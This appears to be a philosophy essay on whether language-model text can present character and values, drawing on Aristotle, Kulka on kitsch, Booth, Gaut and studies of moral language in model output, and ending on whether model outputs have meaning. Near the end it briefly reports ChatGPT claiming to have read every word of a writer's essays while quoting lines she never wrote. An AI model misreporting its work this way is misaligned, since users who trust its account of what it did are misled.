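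Hagel, in *Shaping Character*, doubts that anyone in the classical period had a worked-out theory of which music shows which character. Scholars have often credited one to Damon, an Athenian of the fifth century BCE whom Plato mentions. The details of this theory come from Aristides Quintilianus, who wrote more than six centuries later and sorted notes into male and female. Hagel argues that this system does not even suit the old scales that Aristides connects with Damon. In the *Republic*, Socrates says he doesn't know the modes and relies on what his companion Glaucon happens to know. He leaves the rhythms to Damon, in a passage where Plato makes fun of the technical terms. Aristotle refers readers who want details to the specialists. Other writers partly contradict one another about the character of particular scales, and they never support their claims with technical argument.

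Hagel concludes that Plato and Aristotle relied on educated taste, and that melodies and modes called up feelings that people had come to associate with them at rituals, military occasions and drinking parties. If so, a Dorian tune could make listeners feel steady because they associated it with the steady men who sang it, while a visitor from elsewhere might have felt nothing. What Aristotle heard as likenesses in melodies may then have been signs instead.

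### Hanslick's doubt and the reply for texts

The best-known modern doubt comes from the Viennese critic Eduard Hanslick, who argued in *On the Musically Beautiful* (1854) that a definite feeling depends on a thought. Hope, for example, involves the idea of a happier state to come. Music can't convey that idea, so it can't represent hope. It can present only how a feeling moves, including its speed, its strength and whether it grows or fades, and the same movement suits very different feelings. In a famous aria from Gluck's opera about Orpheus, the hero mourns the loss of Eurydice. Hanslick remarked that words about having found her would fit the melody just as well, or better.

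Plato had said something similar in the *Laws*, in a passage that Brüllmann quotes. His speaker complains that when musicians play the lyre or aulos without words, it is extremely difficult to tell what they intend. The doubt is even more serious for character than for feeling, because courage requires a danger that the person knows about and could run from, and a sequence of notes contains no such danger.

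Text can state what a person thought and what else they could have done. In the *Poetics*, Aristotle says that character is what reveals a choice, meaning the sort of thing a person chooses or avoids when this isn't obvious. Speeches in which the speaker neither chooses nor avoids anything show no character. By this standard, a narrator who says that honesty matters to him shows very little character until honesty requires him to give something up.

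Aristotle also thought that a string of speeches describing characters, however well written, would fail as a tragedy because a tragedy works through its plot. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's translation, the plot should show the kind of thing that a certain type of person would probably or necessarily say or do. A text that presents a character therefore lets readers form expectations about what the character will do.

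Text meets both modern scholars' conditions more easily than the melodies Aristotle discussed. A story unfolds in time and can make an action's purpose clear, which removes the difficulty with the burglary. It can also arouse anger at a particular insult, so the reader's feeling has an object, and a critic can ask whether that object is the right one.

### Kitsch

Text can also work like the aulos, and the modern word for a work that stirs familiar feelings and shows little else is "kitsch". Painters and art dealers in Munich used it from about 1870 for cheap artistic stuff. Klinge and colleagues, whose claim that language models produce kitsch has already come up, take their criteria from the philosopher Tomas Kulka:

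- The work depicts a subject that reliably triggers an unreflective emotional response. Kulka calls these responses "stock emotions", and typical subjects are family, nostalgia and patriotism.
- People can identify the subject instantly and without effort, so the execution has to be competent and conventional.
- The work does not substantially enrich what people associate with the subject.

An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet meets all of these conditions. It reminds its owner of being happy in Paris, but someone with no connection to Paris gets nothing from it. Making such an object fits what Collingwood called arousing an emotion rather than expressing one. Klinge and colleagues also quote the novelist Milan Kundera, who wrote that kitsch causes two tears. The first is for the children running on the grass, and the second is for how nice it is to be moved by them along with all mankind. Moral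 stories are especially likely to cause the second tear, because a reader can easily mistake the pleasure of being moved by honesty for caring about it.

Meeting Kulka's second criterion does not by itself count against a work. Aristotle thought people enjoy likenesses partly because they recognise what is in them, and that someone who has never seen the subject can enjoy only things like the colours or the workmanship. Folk tales are also easy to follow and full of familiar feelings. Kulka's third criterion therefore matters most, but it is the hardest to apply, since a story that adds nothing to an adult's idea of honesty may add a lot to a six-year-old's.

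### Why training might favour kitsch

Klinge and colleagues argue that kitsch is an almost necessary consequence of how developers currently train language models. Pretraining rewards frequent continuations, which favours conventional wording. Some methods of choosing the next word also exclude unlikely words. Content tends towards the conventional for the same reason, because broad emotions such as love and grief appear more often in human writing than any particular complicated emotion.

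Post-training makes text appeal to more people, because the reward model gives high scores to answers that people are likely to enjoy. Aristotle made a similar complaint about professional musicians, who play in contests to please the audience. He argued that the vulgar spectator lowers both the music and the performers, because the performers look to the spectator and "he makes them what they are".

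Both parts of the argument plausibly describe a tendency, but "almost necessary" is too strong. The likely continuation depends on the preceding text. If a user supplies or requests a strange, unsentimental opening page, the most likely next sentence may well be strange and unsentimental too. The reward model also depends on whose preferences developers use to train it. Klinge and colleagues find it hard to imagine a different training method that would solve the problem, but developers could choose raters who dislike easy sentiment, much as Aristotle's solution for music was to educate the judges.

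To defend their premise that models have no inner lives, they consider programs that give a model an internal monologue. They reply that these monologues are kitsch too, since a language model generates them, but here they assume the premise they are defending.

### The experiment with ten pairs of stories

Klinge and colleagues tested whether readers notice the kitsch by pairing each of their ten prize-winning stories, which were about 500 words long, with a GPT-4o counterpart. GPT-4o first summarised the human story's theme in under 20 words, without names or any reference to style, and then wrote the counterpart from that summary alone. Readers saw both stories side by side, without knowing where either came from, and said which was kitschier.

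In a pilot study, 60 people made this judgement and explained in their own words what "kitsch" meant. Overall, they chose the model's story 50.7 percent of the time. The researchers sorted the explanations into four definitions and found that people with different definitions had judged very differently. In the main study, 101 new participants each picked one of the four definitions and then applied it to five pairs.

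| What the reader took "kitsch" to mean | Participants in main study | Model's story judged kitschier, main study | Model's story judged kitschier, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged, using stock feelings | 35 | 85.1% | 68.2% |
| Instantly easy to follow | 17 | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 31.0% |
| Quirky or ironic, for a niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 38.9% |
| All readers | 101 | 59.5% | 50.7% |

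(The pilot total includes five people whose definitions were unclear.)

The first two definitions match Kulka's first two criteria, and about half of the participants in the main study chose one of them. These readers fairly consistently found the model's stories more sentimental or easier to follow. Readers who took "kitsch" to mean bad art usually picked the human story, and all four groups tended to enjoy the model's story more. The overall figure of 59.5 percent is not very informative, because it depends on how many people chose each definition.

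The study also doesn't establish why the stories differed. The human stories had won a competition, while the researchers did not select the model's stories from a large number of attempts. The model also worked from a summary that left out most of what was particular about the original. One summary began "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair", which encourages stock emotion. A human writer asked for a 450-word story from that premise might also produce kitsch, but the study included no such stories for comparison.

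The experiment does not test whether training causes the kitsch. The researchers could have tested this by comparing a model before and after the training stage that uses people's preferences. The experiment also does not test whether models lack artistic intentions, or whether the stories failed to enrich readers' ideas about their subjects, which is Kulka's third criterion. It provides no evidence for the further claims that models produce kitsch in programming and research, or that removing people from the creative process always leads to kitsch. It covers only GPT-4o, which Klinge and colleagues believe is representative of language models in general.

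### Telling a character from a cue

Readers' overall impressions won't separate a text that presents a character from one that only cues a feeling, since a text can do both and the feeling may be the same. Aristotle's remarks on choice and Kulka's criteria suggest a more practical test:

1. Find a choice. Look for a point where somebody could have done something else and had a reason to.
2. Remove the cues, such as tears, weather, small children and words that name the feeling. See whether a reader could still tell what the person cares about.
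3. Put the cues back and change the choice. If the reader would feel much the same, the cues were producing the feeling.
4. Move the person to a new situation. If the text presents a character, a reader should have some idea what the person would do there.

One of the ten pairs shows how this works. In the human story, a father named Tom sits drinking on a park bench, but he takes the bottle out only when the walkers, joggers and cyclists are out of view. His choice shows his shame without the passage naming it, and a reader can guess that he would cross the road to avoid someone he knew. GPT-4o's counterpart shows a little character but mostly stirs emotion. A father named Sam clutches his dead daughter's stuffed lion while the narrator reports his guilt. His one telling choice was to say "Later" when the girl asked to play outside, because he was too drunk and drugged to get up. But the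 golden curls, the screeching tyres and the lion lying untouched by the kerb would make most readers about as sad if he had been asleep with a fever instead. The story ends with "a flicker of resolve" and no action.

In the shopkeeper story, the shopkeeper chooses to walk across town to return a twenty-pound note that its owner has not missed. Without the rain and the narrator's fondness, a reader can still see that he cares about giving people what is theirs, and would expect him to admit an error on a bill. If he instead walks through the same rain, described just as fondly, to collect twenty pounds that somebody owes him, the story may still feel cosy but it no longer shows his honesty. The original story therefore presents a character. The test doesn't depend on who wrote it, so the novelist's, the cynic's and the model's versions all pass.

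They barely pass, because the narrator never seriously considers keeping the note, and Aristotle wanted choices that aren't obvious. The unpaid bill suggested earlier would fix this. A writer who wanted tears could instead make the customer a widow who had saved the note for her grandson's birthday. Readers would probably feel more, but they would learn less about the shopkeeper, because he might now be walking through the rain out of pity.

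## How a text carries values

If a shopkeeper in a story walks across town to return twenty pounds, the walk shows that he values honesty, but the narrator's wording determines whether the story presents honesty as good. If the narrator calls him a soft touch who wasted his evening, readers still see an honest man, but his honesty comes across as foolish.

### Ways of taking a side

Some words carry both a description and a judgement. To call a man cruel is to say that he makes others suffer and to condemn him for it. "Thrifty" and "stingy" can both fit someone who spends little, but "stingy" is a criticism and "thrifty" is praise. Philosophers call such terms "thick" and dispute whether the description can be separated from the judgement, but ordinary readers take in both at once. Idioms can also carry values to readers who know the culture. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American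 accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the Australian phrase "tall poppies", which signals suspicion of open success, with the American saying "the squeaky wheel gets the grease", which favours people who speak up for themselves.

A writer can also take a side by selecting true details. The shopkeeper's honesty looks harder if the narrator mentions his unpaid bill than if the narrator mentions his savings. Emphasis matters too, because a detail that fills a paragraph seems more important than one mentioned in a clause.

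Sentences often presuppose a judgement instead of stating it. "Even Martin wouldn't go as far as lying" presupposes that lying is bad and that Martin's standards are low. An essay that sets out the case for and against keeping a stranger's money also takes a stance, because it treats the question as open.

Viewpoint affects sympathy because readers who follow one person's thoughts learn that person's reasons, but see only other people's actions. The American critic Wayne Booth thought this could win sympathy for characters who don't deserve it. In a passage quoted in *Key Theories of Wayne C. Booth* (2017), he warns that showing a character's mind in depth can blind readers to judgements the character doesn't share.

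The plot can convey values by rewarding some kinds of conduct and punishing others, but these outcomes can mislead. A novel in which the swindler dies rich may be a bitter attack on swindling, so readers need the narrator's tone to interpret the ending.

### One dismissal, told twice

Suppose Mrs Pell, a bakery owner, has dismissed her assistant Colin. The following two accounts are both accurate, and the numbers mark where the valence changes.

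In the first version, Mrs Pell had trusted Colin with the till for six years (1). That winter he stole from it three times, forty pounds in all (2). When she asked him about it, he confessed (3). She let him go on the Friday (4), paid him to the end of the month and spared him the police (5). By Easter the shop was busier than ever (6).

In the second version, Colin had opened the shop at five every morning for six years (1). That winter, when he was behind with his rent, he took forty pounds from the till (2). When Mrs Pell asked him about it, he told her the truth (3). She sacked him on the Friday (4). By Easter her niece had his job (6).

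| Place | First version | Second version | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her trust | His early mornings | The viewpoint. The theft will look like a betrayal, or the dismissal will look ungrateful. |
| 2 | "Stole", three times | "Took", behind with his rent | A plain word replaces a judging one, and his reason replaces the number of thefts. |
| 3 | "Confessed" | "Told her the truth" | The same reply counts as guilt or as honesty. |
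| 4 | "Let him go" | "Sacked him" | The dismissal sounds gentle or harsh. |
| 5 | His pay, and "spared him the police" | Left out | Her leniency disappears. "Spared" also treats it as settled that he deserved the police. |
| 6 | A busy shop | The niece has his job | The outcome rewards her decision, or hints at a selfish motive for it. |

Neither version includes a judgement about who was right. Changing a single word may not remove a text's slant. The first version would still favour Mrs Pell if "took" replaced "stole", because her trust, her leniency and her busy shop would remain. A program that looked only for moral vocabulary would miss the effect of mentioning the niece.

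Even if a user asks a language model only for a short account of the dismissal, the text has to mention someone first and leave something out.

### The author whom readers infer

Readers of the first version may picture a writer who sympathises with employers. Booth called this inferred figure the implied author in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961). He says the implied author chooses, consciously or not, what we read, and is "the sum of his own choices" (quoted by the Estonian dictionary portal Sõnaveeb). Readers look for signs of this figure's norms to work out which traits the text favours.

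Booth held that a writer creates a somewhat different version of himself in each work. In notes on Booth, Ogden traces the idea to a remark that George Eliot's readers remember a "second self" who writes the books while the historical woman stays out of sight. Critics can therefore call a novel generous even if they know the novelist was mean.

Readers can infer an implied author from a model's story as they do from a novelist's. But Booth also thinks a writer creates the implied author by making choices, and it is doubtful whether a program that selects likely words chooses in his sense. If it doesn't, readers are inferring a person from words that nobody chose. Folk tales are a partial precedent. Many tellers have altered them and no single person chose the whole, but readers can still find a tale shrewd or pious.

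Jenefer Robinson's essay *Style and Personality in the Literary Work* explains how readers infer a writer's personality from wording. It treats a writer's individual style as a way of doing things, such as describing characters or commenting on the action, that expresses qualities of mind and character the writer seems to have. A long sentence becomes a feature of style if it contributes to a hesitant or scrupulous way of describing people, not merely because it is long. Since the writer may only seem to have these qualities, a style can convey a personality that the writer doesn't have.

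*The Implied Painter* (Brassey, 2019) discusses Robinson's similar view of pictures, on which an implied persona "unifies" and "specifies" what a work expresses. The bakery example shows how this could apply to text. On its own, "let him go" might be tactful or evasive. Alongside "trusted" and "spared", it helps express the attitude of someone who thinks Mrs Pell behaved well.

Not everyone accepts that style reveals a writer's personality. Robinson, in *Style and personality*, reports Michel Foucault's more extreme view that a unified style is just one principle people use to assign an author to works of a certain status. On this view style is a social construction, so a model's text would have a style if readers treated it as that sort of work. This explains why nobody looks for the personality behind a parking notice, but not why readers who do look find sympathy for Mrs Pell in one version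 and for Colin in the other.

### Gaut on the responses a work calls for

Berys Gaut, a philosopher of art, gives an argument that connects what a work asks of its audience with moral judgement. It is one of three arguments for a view he calls ethicism, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Art, Emotion and Ethics*. The argument runs as follows:

1. A work shows an attitude by calling for certain responses to what it depicts. A comedy that presents a beating as funny calls for amusement at the beating.
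2. People can judge such responses morally, even when the events are fictional.
3. If a response is unethical, the events don't merit it.
4. Calling for a response that the events don't merit is a failure in the work, and an aesthetic one, because the responses a work calls for matter to it as art.
5. So a work that shows a bad attitude in this way is, to that extent, worse as art. By a parallel argument, a good attitude makes a work better.

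Under the first premise, a work can call for a response that its audience doesn't have. Many horror films use loud, atonal music to call for fear but aren't frightening. A work can also depict evil without approving of it. The outline *Gaut, The Ethical Criticism of Art* gives Sade's *Juliette* as a novel that does both, because it depicts sexual torture and invites readers to admire it and find it arousing. A work's stated attitude can also differ from the one it shows, as when a novel claims to condemn certain sexual acts but describes them in a prying, titillated way. Similarly, if a model's story relishes the hero's revenge for a page and then ends with a line about forgiveness, it still calls for readers to enjoy the revenge.

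Critics of the second premise say that no real person suffers in a fiction, so responses to it harm nobody. Gaut replies that the responses are real, so other people can reasonably think worse of someone who enjoys sadistic cruelty in a novel. The words "to that extent" in the conclusion allow for other merits and faults. Gaut thinks, for example, that *Uncle Tom's Cabin* has admirable attitudes but is an uninspired novel.

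In *Fatal Prescription*, Stear objects that "prescribe", Gaut's term for calling for a response, has two meanings. A work may attempt to elicit a response to what it depicts, or it may endorse that response to similar things in the real world. Horror comedies attempt to make people laugh at decapitations, but they don't recommend laughing at real ones. Käthe Kollwitz's lithograph of a family with a dying child does both, since it elicits sympathy for the family and recommends sympathy for people in real poverty.

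According to Stear, only endorsing a bad response makes a work morally flawed, and only attempting to elicit one can make it aesthetically flawed. If so, the argument joins two separate faults without showing that one explains the other, which is a serious problem for its fourth and fifth premises as an argument about art. But the claim that text can convey values relies only on the first two premises, and Stear accepts that a work that endorses an unethical response shows an unethical attitude.

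### Whose attitudes are they?

Stear's distinction creates a difficulty for machine-written text because he agrees with Gaut that authors' intentions help determine what a work endorses. Two works could have the same words while one endorses an immoral attitude and the other subtly satirises it. The first bakery story could be a sincere defence of Mrs Pell or a parody of how employers talk. If a model wrote it and intended neither, it is unclear what would determine which it is.

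The user might supply the intention behind the attitude a text expresses. Someone who asks for a parody, reads the result and posts it as a parody has intentions much like an author's. This explanation works well if the user wanted the attitude or adopted it afterwards, but poorly if the user asked for "a short story about a bakery" and never noticed that it sided with the owner.

Developers have attitudes too, but theirs are mostly general. A company may want its model's text to favour honesty, and when the text does, the company can reasonably count that attitude as its own. But nobody at the company has a view about Colin, and neither do the people whose writing the model learned from. Those people's habits may explain why the story sides with Mrs Pell, but someone can cause an attitude to appear in a text without having it towards the people in that text.

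Another answer is that the attitude belongs to the implied author and to no real person. This fits how readers already talk about folk tales, and it accounts for details that neither the user nor the developers intended. But it can't help readers decide whether the bakery story is a parody, because they infer the implied author from the same ambiguous words.

The values in most machine-written text are best attributed to an implied author, provided we accept some indeterminacy. When wording and convention make clear that something is presented as good or bad, as in "spared him the police", the text conveys that value even if no real person holds it. When only an intention could settle whether a passage is endorsement or satire, and nobody had one, there may be no fact of the matter. Real people still matter to the separate question of who should answer for the story. If the user publishes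 it under her own name, it is reasonable to ask her why it treats Colin so coldly.

### What researchers have measured in model text

The earliest evidence comes from Johnson and colleagues, who tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 between June and October 2021. That version, which no longer exists, had little training beyond predicting text. They asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works that expressed clear values. Its summaries presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, turned Simone de Beauvoir's feminist criticism into dating advice that assumed fixed differences between the sexes, and made a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a case for controlling immigration. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better, perhaps because many countries had negotiated the wording.

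Johnson and colleagues connect these changes with the training data, over 93 percent of which was in English and much of it American. That explanation is plausible for the changes involving guns and liberty, but a small set of chosen examples can't show how often such changes happened. The results are also old, and they don't show that current models summarise so badly.

Greco, La Cava and colleagues at the University of Calabria ran a larger experiment on rewriting, described in *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions* (2025). They gave twelve small open models, four of them altered to remove refusals, 20,980 texts from social media and the news. They asked each model to revise, rewrite or continue the texts. The prompts did not mention morality.

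A separate program then scored each text from 0 to 1 on five moral dimensions: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each paired with its opposite. These come from moral foundations theory, which psychologists developed to explain differences in moral judgement between people and cultures. The researchers measured two kinds of change:

- The change in order is the share of the ten possible pairs of dimensions that swap places. If loyalty scored above care before rewriting and below it afterwards, that pair has swapped.
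- The change in strength is the average rise or fall across the five dimensions, after a formula gives extra weight to changes around 0.5. Each score *x* becomes *x* + 0.5σ(10(*x* − 0.5)), where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore counts as about 0.43, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 as only 0.25.

| Task | Change in order, lowest to highest model | Change in strength, lowest to highest model |
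|---|---|---|
| Revise | 0.08 to 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.04 |
| Rewrite | 0.12 to 0.25 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Continue | 0.28 to 0.31 | 0.22 to 0.45 |

When the models revised or rewrote a text, they left the overall strength of its moral language almost unchanged but swapped roughly one or two pairs in ten. When they continued a text, they made its moral language considerably stronger, and they usually added some, mostly about authority and loyalty, even when the original had none. Ten of the twelve models still increased the overall strength when asked to play down a particular moral dimension in their continuation.

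These scores measure how strongly a dimension is present, not which side the text takes, so both bakery stories could score high for fairness and cheating even though they favour different people. The scoring program's labels also fully matched those of human annotators on only 10,490 of 80,700 morally labelled texts. Greco and colleagues used only those matching texts, but no annotators checked the models' versions, so the program may have scored many of them wrongly.

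Other studies found changes in what people argue for in their writing, as well as in its moral vocabulary. In an experiment in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), extensive use of a model increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on the assigned question by nearly 70 percent. A writer who considers a question settled may therefore end up with text that treats it as open. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes how models rewrote people's varied emails in a more formal and empathetic tone.

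Model text can be less moralising than human text. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), articles written by models scored lower than those written by people on moral language and on values such as tradition and conformity. This may be because public health writers want to urge readers to protect others, while a model asked to explain a disease only explains it.

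Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models from six companies 116 short descriptions of bad or odd behaviour and asked them to rate how wrong each was from 0 to 4. One described an employee joking with competitors about his company's poor year. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models on average judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely, with the largest gap on loyalty. Models from the same company tended to resemble one another, and larger, more capable models were generally further from the human average. Kirgis suggests that the loyalty gap arises because loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. The employee's joke fits this explanation, since he was presumably telling the truth, but Kirgis did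 not test the explanation.

### Values in ordinary conversations

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) studied the values in what Anthropic's Claude wrote to its users, rather than in a model's answers to a questionnaire. From 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, the researchers kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies needed interpretation more than facts. A Claude model then named the values that each reply showed, which gave 3,307 different values in total.

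Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. They judge this from the replies, not from claims about the model's internals. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't match its description, a reply that suggests reshaping the role shows "personal agency", while one that suggests using the job to learn new skills shows "professional growth". The choice of advice conveys the value, even if the reply never says that agency or growth is good.

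The most common values were helpfulness (in 23.4 percent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). The text may have some of these qualities without presenting them as good. For example, an answer about tax can be thorough without implying that thoroughness is a good thing.

The replies in which Claude opposed a user are more informative. Claude strongly resisted users in 3.0 percent of conversations, often when they wanted harmful or unethical content, and it then tended to state ethical values openly. Claude and the user expressed the same value 20.1 percent of the time when Claude supported the user's values, compared with 1.2 percent when it strongly resisted. Some values in Claude's text may therefore be the user's, repeated back.

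Human reviewers agreed with the extracted values 98.8 percent of the time. This is good evidence against gross errors but weaker evidence against bias, because a reviewer may accept "helpfulness" as a fair label even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may be biased towards finding helpfulness in Claude's replies.

### Why model answers can look morally better

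*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tested how readers judge the moral character of a text. The researchers showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or wasn't wrong. In each pair, a university student had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. Readers did not know this, and only seven guessed that some passages came from a machine. They rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, trustworthy and fair, and inferred from these few sentences that the writer was more virtuous and a better person.

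Readers' preference for GPT-4 was consistent but modest. Across the ten pairs, the average reader chose GPT-4 as more virtuous about one more time than they chose the student, and as more intelligent about three more times. Readers did not reliably choose either as more compassionate.

*Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the perceived superiority to style. One pair of passages about an armed robbery makes this plausible. Both condemn the robber, but GPT-4's is more formal and sounds more impartial. The student writes that he robbed someone "just to feed his addiction", while GPT-4 calls the act "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy".

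Aharoni and colleagues warned that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use word choice to work out what a writer means. The bakery stories support this, since "confessed" and "told her the truth" differ in both style and content. But formality can be separated from moral judgement. A swindler can write formally, so readers who treat formality as a sign of virtue are mistaken, and post-training gives models plenty of practice at writing formally.

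### Do readers put the values there?

If style can mislead readers this easily, they may be seeing values in model text that aren't there. Their beliefs about who wrote a text do affect how they respond to it. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with moral justifications they thought a person had written, regardless of who had written them.

But texts from different models differ in regular ways under the same test, which should not happen if readers supplied all the values. In the experiment by Greco and colleagues, the same three models changed the order of the moral dimensions least, whether the task was revising, rewriting or continuing a text. De Duro and Franchino (2025) gave several models identical prompts and found distinct styles of communication, though all the models shared a positive slant. Kirgis's results are harder still to attribute to readers, because the models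 produced the severity ratings themselves. The moral language in the models' written justifications also differed by company, in ways that resembled the differences in ratings.

The regularity has limits. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the way researchers ask for a verdict can determine whether a model blames or excuses the narrator of a story. Kirgis used one question format throughout, so another format might have given different profiles. But a simple preference for low numbers can't explain his results, because it would have lowered the ratings for care as well as loyalty.

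English has rules that inkblots lack. A reader who thinks "spared him the police" criticises Mrs Pell's leniency has probably misunderstood the phrase, but someone who sees no bat in an inkblot hasn't misunderstood it. This difference remains even if most people see a bat in one inkblot and two dancers in another when neither is on the paper, as someone who still favours projection could point out.

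Projection is a much better explanation of the person readers imagine behind the words. The differences between models show that their texts favour different things, but not whether any model holds those values. A reader who notices that the first bakery story sides with Mrs Pell has read it correctly. If they also picture a writer who once owned a shop and caught an assistant stealing, they have invented that part.

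## Whether a moral statement needs a speaker who means it

Advice tells people how to act, whereas a story can favour honesty without doing so. Suppose a customer gets home, finds that a shop gave him twenty pounds too much in change, and asks a language model what to do. It answers, "You ought to return the money." If a friend had said this, the customer could ask whether the friend believed it, and complain later if the advice was careless. He can do neither with a model that has no beliefs, so perhaps it has not advised him at all. Some philosophers go further and deny that the model's words mean anything.

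### The case for meaninglessness

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

1. An expression has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. They expect most people to judge that she has said something false, even though her listeners would take her to mean the baseball bat. They conclude that her intention determines what "bat" refers to. Words such as "tall" also depend on the speaker's intention. A boy of 130 centimetres is tall if the speaker is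 comparing him with other five-year-olds, and short if the speaker is comparing him with people in general.

The premise also applies to unambiguous words, because any sound or mark could mean anything under some possible convention. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, so a speaker has to be using one set of conventions or the other. Speakers do not have to think about this. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal that helps to explain why she spoke. She cannot make a word mean whatever she likes, because conventions limit what she can reasonably expect listeners to understand.

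The customer's answer contains a gap of this kind, because "ought" can give moral advice (the money belongs to someone else) or prudential advice (the shop has a camera). If a friend said the sentence, the friend's intention would settle which was meant. If nothing settles this when a model produces the sentence, there is no fact about whether the sentence is about honesty.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case for the second premise on how models work. A model processes numbered fragments of text, and they say that it gives "bat" the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its numbers marks them as language. Its training rewards it for predicting fragments, so any implicit beliefs it has would be about which fragments tend to occur together. It also chooses each fragment partly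 at random, whereas Sita chooses among phrases that express the same thought.

The claim about vectors is true only of the first step. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, explain that a model then adjusts each word's vector to fit the words around it. Training pushes occurrences of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" in one direction, and occurrences near "din" and "banging" in another. They cite strong evidence that models encode fine-grained word senses this way. This encoding isn't an intention, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that numbers learned from text represent bats or rackets. But the model does distinguish the two words internally, so the second premise needs more support than they give it.

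Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why the outputs seem meaningful. They adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence. Someone who finds the trail can hardly help reading it, and in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote it. They call what the reader supplies "ersatz meaning", and accept that people can learn from it. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, readers take "bats" to mean the animal because that interpretation is relevant and likely to be informative. On this view, the customer can usefully treat "ought" as moral, but any regard for honesty he finds in the sentence comes from his own pretence.

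### Waves, slips and misdirected messages

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels made a similar claim in their 1982 essay "Against Theory". They imagined a walker on a beach who sees a wave recede and leave a Wordsworth poem in the sand. As Bewes recounts in *What if?*, they allow only two explanations. Either some agent, such as a living sea or the poet's ghost, intended the marks, or the marks are accidents that resemble words but mean nothing. They rule out a poem with a meaning but no author, because they hold that a text's meaning and its author's intention are the same thing.

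Bewes replies that an author's intentions contribute to a work's meaning but don't determine it. Toni Morrison, for example, found the history of African Americans in books by Edgar Allan Poe and Willa Cather, whatever those authors intended. This shows that a text can mean more than its author had in mind. But Poe and Cather did intend to write English sentences, so the example doesn't show that words can have meaning when nobody intended anything.

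Stone and Stojnić defend that stronger claim. They agree that waves write no words, and they think today's chatbots probably lack intentions to communicate, but they deny that words need such intentions. Their evidence comes from human mistakes. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" instead. The sentence is false, and the speaker would lose the point in a quiz, although they never intended to use the word "rats". In another example, a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child and sends it to a nurse by mistake. A nurse who then tests a patient has misunderstood what the doctor meant, but has read the words correctly and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

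Stone and Stojnić hold that a mark is a word because of how it came about. People store words they have picked up from earlier users, and they produce a word when one of those stored items shapes what comes out. A model's training on human text also leaves it with representations of words that shape its output, whereas a wave has no such store. They compare the model to a chess program, which makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

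This account also gives the right result for Sita. The stored word for the animal shaped her sentence, so she said something false about an animal. If word selection can explain the example as well as an intention can, the example doesn't support the first premise over its rival.

Context-sensitive words like "ought" are harder. Stone and Stojnić think that rules of language, including rules about how sentences connect, determine much of the meaning that other philosophers attribute to speakers' intentions. "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there" presents the second sentence as explaining the first. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach", readers still look for an explanation and can't find one. The same rules could determine what "ought" means in the customer's case. The "ought" would be moral if the model continues "It belongs to the shop" and prudential if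 it continues "There is a camera above the till". Without context, a sentence's meaning might remain unsettled, as the bakery story's did when nothing showed whether it was a parody.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy has meaning, because it preserves the meaning of the original, but they deny that models preserve meaning. They argue that a model's outputs are not sensitive to meaning. If a community's language had the same word patterns as English but entirely different meanings, a model trained on its texts would end up with the same numbers and the same outputs. But a photocopier in that community would also produce the same marks, so insensitivity to meaning can't be what deprives a text of meaning. The remaining difference is that models recombine words instead of copying whole texts, but people also recombine inherited words when they compose new sentences.

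Ordinary criticism of chatbots also favours Stone and Stojnić. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It claimed to have read every word and quoted lines she had not written. When we object that these claims were false, we treat them as meaningful. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could rephrase the objection as being about the false beliefs readers would form, but it is simpler to accept that the sentences had their usual meanings and were untrue.

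### Saying, advising and bringing about

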